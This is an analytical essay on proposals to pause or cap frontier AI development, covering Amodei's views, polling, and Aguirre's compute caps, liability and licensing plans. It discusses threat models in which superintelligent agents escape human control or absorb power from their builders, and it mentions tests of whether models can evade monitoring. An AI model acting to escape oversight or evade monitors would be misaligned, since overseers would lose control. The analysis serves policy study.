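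By November Amodei was less open to a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This brings him closer to FLI on regulation, though he still rejects the pause its letter called for.

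### The case against reviving a pause

The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, responded to Anthropic's June post by arguing against any global pause. The group said a pause would need the cooperation of every government and every company in the computer industry. It argued that the United States, China, Russia and others would not trust each other enough to stop, or let rivals inspect their most advanced hardware and software, and that nobody could force a powerful state to comply even if inspectors caught it cheating. It added that an effective pause would require systematic surveillance of computing around the world.

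The group does not think Anthropic's research on verification will solve this. It once tried to help create a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that people knew what to do but could not get rival states to commit. It also worries that talk of dangerous AI encourages the US government to treat AI as a weapon, as it once treated encryption.

Favaro and Clark concede much of the argument about trust and verification. They add that a pause would need to include only well-resourced labs at or near the frontier in several countries. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. That would make the problem smaller, but those are the two countries with the strongest reasons to distrust each other.

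The Internet Governance Project also makes the weaker argument that humans are "still around" three years after FLI's warning. FLI warned of risks from systems that did not yet exist, and did not predict extinction by 2026.

### What polls show

Shortly after FLI published the letter, the polling company YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Between 58% and 61% were in favour, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. A pause was popular within weeks of the letter, although many respondents had probably only just heard of the idea.

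FLI commissioned its own survey of 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and released the results with its call to prohibit superintelligence. News reports and FLI describe the main result differently. According to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence*, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI development. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), instead describes the 64% as people who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The release is now dated March 2026, though FLI launched the campaign in October 2025.

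FLI's version is the better guide because FLI commissioned the survey, though neither version gives the exact wording of the question. The difference matters because someone could want proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence and still be happy for companies to keep improving today's models. Tegmark overstated another result when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". FLI reported that 5% supported the current state of unregulated development, and the other 95% would include anyone who was undecided.

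A newer poll also found 64%, but on a different question. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 US adults about the speed of AI development on 24–28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

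CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that, in a poll from the same month, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious (53% to 29%) in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). AI researchers may be less worried about catastrophe than the public debate suggests. McKay cites a University College London survey of about 4,000 researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their top concern.

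None of these polls on pausing or speed has a baseline from before March 2023, but the Pew Research Center has tracked broader attitudes toward AI since 2021. It asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% in August 2023 and was still about half in 2025.

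### Did the letter cause any of this?

Opinion changed between Pew's surveys in December 2022 and August 2023, so FLI's letter may have contributed, but so may other events. Millions of people first used ChatGPT in those months, after OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the letter, and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction followed in May. The two surveys cannot separate the effects of these events, and Pew did not ask people what had changed their minds.

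Work on some of the policies that followed the letter had begun before it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and EU governments were already discussing rules for general-purpose AI in 2022. Britain announced its taskforce in March 2023, shortly before FLI published the letter. FLI may have sped up or strengthened these efforts, but it did not start them.

The best evidence that the letter had direct influence comes from people who cited it when they acted. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published their own open letter. They mentioned FLI's letter and rejected some of its more alarming claims, but agreed that powerful AI needed much more political attention. They asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to call a global summit.

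This shows that lawmakers with real power over the Act had read FLI's letter within weeks and found it useful to cite. They may have acted the same way without it, since they were already negotiating the law and politicians often cite a famous document to support something they already want. Britain, not the two presidents the lawmakers had addressed, called the summit held that November. Showing that the letter changed the Act or led to the summit would require drafts, minutes or testimony from officials who changed their position because of it.

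The evidence for 2026 points mainly to other causes. Favaro and Clark do not mention FLI's letter in their June post, and neither do the employees in *Pacing the Frontier*. When the White House was considering tests of new models in May, FLI itself called Anthropic's Mythos "a wakeup call", in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026). Amodei does cite the letter, but he says he thought the idea was wrong at the time, and that he changed course because of faster progress and the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in presenting his change of mind as a response to new facts, since otherwise he would have to admit that FLI was right in 2023 and that Anthropic should have slowed down then.

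## The argument of "Keep the Future Human"

Aguirre had worked out most of his position by the end of 2023, before Amodei changed his mind in 2026 about slowing down. He posted the first version of *Keep the Future Human* in November 2023, eight months after the pause letter. He revised it in February and September 2024, when he was calling it "Close the Gates", and published the final version in March 2025. He therefore already opposed building AGI when he spoke to Filan. After that, FLI's campaigning changed more than his views did, and it came to match his position. Aguirre writes that the essay gives his own opinions, not FLI's official position, though he considers the two compatible.

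In October 2025 FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call for a ban. The ban would cover less than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter but would last longer.

| | What should stop | For how long | Who enforces it | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The labs, or governments if the labs refuse | The end of the period, which labs would use to write safety protocols |
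| Interview, October 2024 | Development of AGI and superintelligence | No fixed length | Unspecified | A much better system for managing risk; for superintelligence, guarantees such as a proof of safety |
| Essay, March 2025 | AI above the compute caps, and AGI without safety guarantees | No fixed length | National regulators, later an international agency | For the caps, international agreement; for AGI, an approved safety case |
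| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed length | Unspecified | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |

Aguirre cites an estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. His cap of 10^27 FLOP would let developers use about 50 times as much, so on training size alone, his limit is much looser than the one FLI asked for in 2023. He relies on liability and licensing to restrain models below the cap. FLI left numbers and enforcement out of the Statement, which probably made it easier to sign but gives a government little to put into law.

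### Why Aguirre would stop before AGI

Some AI systems already have autonomy, generality or intelligence in Aguirre's sense, but not all three. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, outperforms experts, but only at that task. GPT-4 could attempt almost anything, but it worked below expert level and with a person directing it. Aguirre thinks people can manage systems like these because each lacks at least one of the three properties. He sees the worst risks in systems that combine all three, as only humans have so far.

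It is also what companies want, he argues, because an AI with all three can replace a worker outright. Labour costs are a large share of a world economy of about $100 trillion. Governments want AGI for military advantage. Companies and governments both assume that whoever builds it will hold the power it brings.

Aguirre thinks AGI would absorb power instead. A chief executive whose competitors let AI make faster and better decisions has to do the same, and may end up doing little more than approving what the AI recommends.

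Aguirre sees four ways a race between countries could end. The racers could stop, by agreement or under force; one could win and stop the others; they could destroy each other's ability to continue; or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. To win, a country would have to get there first and also stop its rivals. Some of those rivals have nuclear weapons and would have strong reasons to attack before it could stop them. If several countries get there together, Aguirre expects them to lose control of their systems or go to war.

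Aguirre says little about the possibility of a stable standoff. For decades, the United States and the Soviet Union were able to destroy each other but never did, and he uses the Cold War as an example of rivals who realised that neither could win. A similar balance might hold between countries with powerful AI, but only if each could control its own systems. Most of his case therefore depends on whether control is possible.

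### Ferns, kindergartners and chief executives

Aguirre extends his analogy of the kindergartners and the chief executive in the essay. He imagines a company head whose staff work a hundred times faster than their boss, and then a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws said "do what the fern wants", the fern could not follow what the company was doing, let alone direct it.

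He extends the fern story to criticize the labs' plan of using each generation of AI to align the next. The fern charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but what the company does for the fern depends on whether its leaders happen to care about ferns.

These analogies show that giving orders is a poor way to control something much faster and more capable than oneself. They are weaker evidence about design, because the kindergartners did not make the chief executive or choose what the executive wants, while AI developers have some influence over a system's goals. Aguirre replies that training can make a system act as if it cares about people, but that no known method makes it reliably care. That claim is about the current state of research, and the analogies add no evidence for it. Shareholders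 also control executives who know far more than they do, but they have help from courts, auditors and rival executives, all of which a superintelligence might outmatch.

Aguirre also appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. As he puts it, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. He concludes that the impossibility of controlling a superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact". But a controller needs only enough variety to handle whatever would disturb the outcome it regulates. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature without tracking every molecule in it. The law therefore does not rule out a dependable off-switch. In a footnote, Aguirre concedes that the formal results are not as thorough as those in pure mathematics, and that some carefully built system might have provable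 safety properties.

Aguirre was more careful in the interview, where he left open whether the problem has a solution. This weaker claim is enough to support his policy, because if nobody knows whether control is possible, it makes sense to find out before building the system.

### Four measures

Aguirre would start by making developers report their compute. A standards body would define how to count it, and developers would declare any model above 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP/s in operation. Good-faith quarterly estimates would be enough at first. Later, each output would carry a cryptographic record of the compute behind it.

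Governments would also impose hard caps of 10^27 FLOP on total compute and 10^20 FLOP/s on how fast a system runs. A system running at the capped speed would perform 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed roughly 10^20 FLOP/s to solve abstract puzzles as fast as a person, so the speed cap would have held such a model to about human speed on hard problems.

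Aguirre thinks the caps are enforceable because only a few companies make advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them. Any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. A station could also check a chip's location by timing its signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The United States would begin by ordering companies to stop training runs above the cap, and could withdraw the order if other countries refused to follow. Eventually an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the limits.

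His third measure is strict liability for AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable. Developers would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were at fault, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A "safe harbour" would exempt developers from strict liability if they showed that their system was weak, narrow, passive, provably controllable or used little compute. Aguirre wants strict liability in place soon because regulation can take as long as the EU's AI Act did.

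Licensing would come last, and its requirements would depend on how many of the three properties a system had. A developer whose system was strong in two would have to register it before training and pass independent audits before release. For a system strong in all three, regulators would have to approve a safety plan before training, and the developer would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm and build in an off-switch that nobody could remove. Aguirre concludes that "we must not build AGI", but he would allow it under a guarantee that no developer can give at present. He says a guarantee should consist of a probability and a reason to believe it, but he does not say how low the probability should be.

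### The compute cap 21 months later

Aguirre's cap was higher than the training compute of any model that existed when he published the essay, and by December 2026 it would still have stopped few models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released figures on how Anthropic trains its models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a tenth of the cap, and some of these set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

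The word "most" allows exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models had probably used more. He guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5 and 1.5 × 10^27 for a bigger model due to start training in January 2027. These are estimates from outside the company, but if they are right, the cap would stop the bigger model.

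A fixed cap also grows looser as algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical scale for comparing models that have not taken the same tests. They combined it with data on training compute to separate the effect of better software from that of more computing power. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the work, gives the result: each year, developers need about six times less compute to reach the same capability. Over the 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026, that comes to

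6^(21/12) ≈ 23.

A developer at the cap in December 2026 could therefore achieve with 10^27 FLOP what would have taken 2.3 × 10^28 when Aguirre published the essay. To keep the cap equally strict, regulators would have had to lower it to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The sixfold rate is an average over past models and may not hold exactly, but the cap would loosen at lower rates too. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed fell 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cap would loosen about fivefold over the same period.

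Aguirre anticipates this problem. He writes that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, so he makes the caps adjustable and lets the international agency lower them as algorithms improve. He adds that compute may become "largely irrelevant", in which case regulators would have to judge systems by their capabilities or risks. But lowering a cap is harder than setting one, because a cap lowered to 4 × 10^25 FLOP could ban models that people already use, and Aguirre warns that it is very difficult to withdraw a system after its release.

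Kaplan's figures cause more trouble for the liability plan. Aguirre puts the safe harbour for small models at least ten times below the caps, at 10^26 FLOP or less. If lawmakers set it at 10^26, most of the Claude models of 2026 could meet the training-compute condition for avoiding strict liability, but they would also have to run below 10^19 FLOP/s.

Aguirre partly answers this in his first appendix by counting compute more broadly than companies usually do. If a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, he adds the larger model's training compute to the total. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train and learned from one that took 3 × 10^26 would count as 4 × 10^26, which is over the safe harbour limit but under the cap. According to backslashN, the figure for Claude includes reinforcement learning and other later training, but it may not include the compute used to train models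 that supplied training data.

Aguirre's definition also includes every computation that could have changed an output, back to the last significant change by a person. On a strict reading, this includes the compute used to train an older model that wrote training code for a newer one, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. Ten earlier models of 10^26 FLOP each would use up the whole cap. This could make the cap a real limit on AI that builds its own successors. But auditors would have to judge which human edits to AI-written code were significant, and a compute cap was attractive because it avoided such judgements.

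Better algorithms also make secret projects easier. A cluster just below Aguirre's 10^18 FLOP/s line would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to perform 10^26 FLOP. After a year in which algorithms became six times more efficient, the same cluster could match the capability of that three-year run in about six months.

For these reasons, compute is better used to decide which models to examine than to judge whether they are safe. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds to select models for evaluation, then updating the thresholds and adding other measures. Anthropic is moving in this direction. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), it has recommended since June 2026 that rules for large developers apply from 10^25 FLOP, which is also Aguirre's reporting threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of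 10^26 on its own would miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has instead suggested limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Aguirre's measure avoids this problem because it includes the compute used for reinforcement learning. Anthropic would rather combine tests of what a finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. This is close to the system Aguirre expected to need if compute stopped being a good guide.

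### Tool AI and the pull towards agents

Aguirre wants companies to keep building what he calls Tool AI, which stays under human control because it lacks at least one of the three properties. He thinks it could provide nearly everything people want from AGI. AlphaFold, a narrow model, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. Developers could combine narrow models with ordinary software into larger systems whose workings people can understand.

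Aguirre admits that waiting would delay cures for diseases and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that if people wait until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still get its benefits, while a mistake made in a hurry could be permanent. This understates the loss from a delay of decades, since many people alive today would die before the benefits came. His argument is stronger if the delay is a few years or the chance of catastrophe is high.

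Another objection is that companies will tend to turn tool AIs into agents. In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that companies selling agents would beat those selling only tools, partly because agents can act without waiting for a person. He also expected agents to become more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own actions can choose which data to learn from and how to use its computing power.

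Aguirre concedes part of this in a footnote, where he writes that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan poorly, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either change would remove some of what customers pay for, so he needs strict liability to make autonomy expensive.

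Events since then favour Branwen's prediction. Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if it can carry out tasks with many steps without much supervision, or if someone could easily make it do so. GPT-4 did not meet this test. METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face suggest that the leading models of 2026 do, and they probably now meet his standard for all three properties, at least in software. Aguirre designed his licensing system to stop companies before they reached that point. If governments adopted it today, developers would have to give guarantees for models that are already on sale, or withdraw them.

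### Aguirre's later essays and a wider coalition

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power from the people who built them. The essay expands on one step in the argument of *Keep the Future Human*. That step matters most for his attempt to persuade governments, because a state that expects to lose control of superintelligence has no military reason to race to build it. He published another essay, *A Better Path for AI*, in 2026.

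A coalition that extended well beyond AI researchers issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. The declaration's supporters, like Aguirre, want humans to stay in charge of AI and companies to be legally accountable for it. But people can share those aims and still disagree about a compute cap, or about who should have the power to switch off a data centre. Aguirre's plan also depends on the United States and China each deciding, for its own reasons, that it does not want superintelligence.
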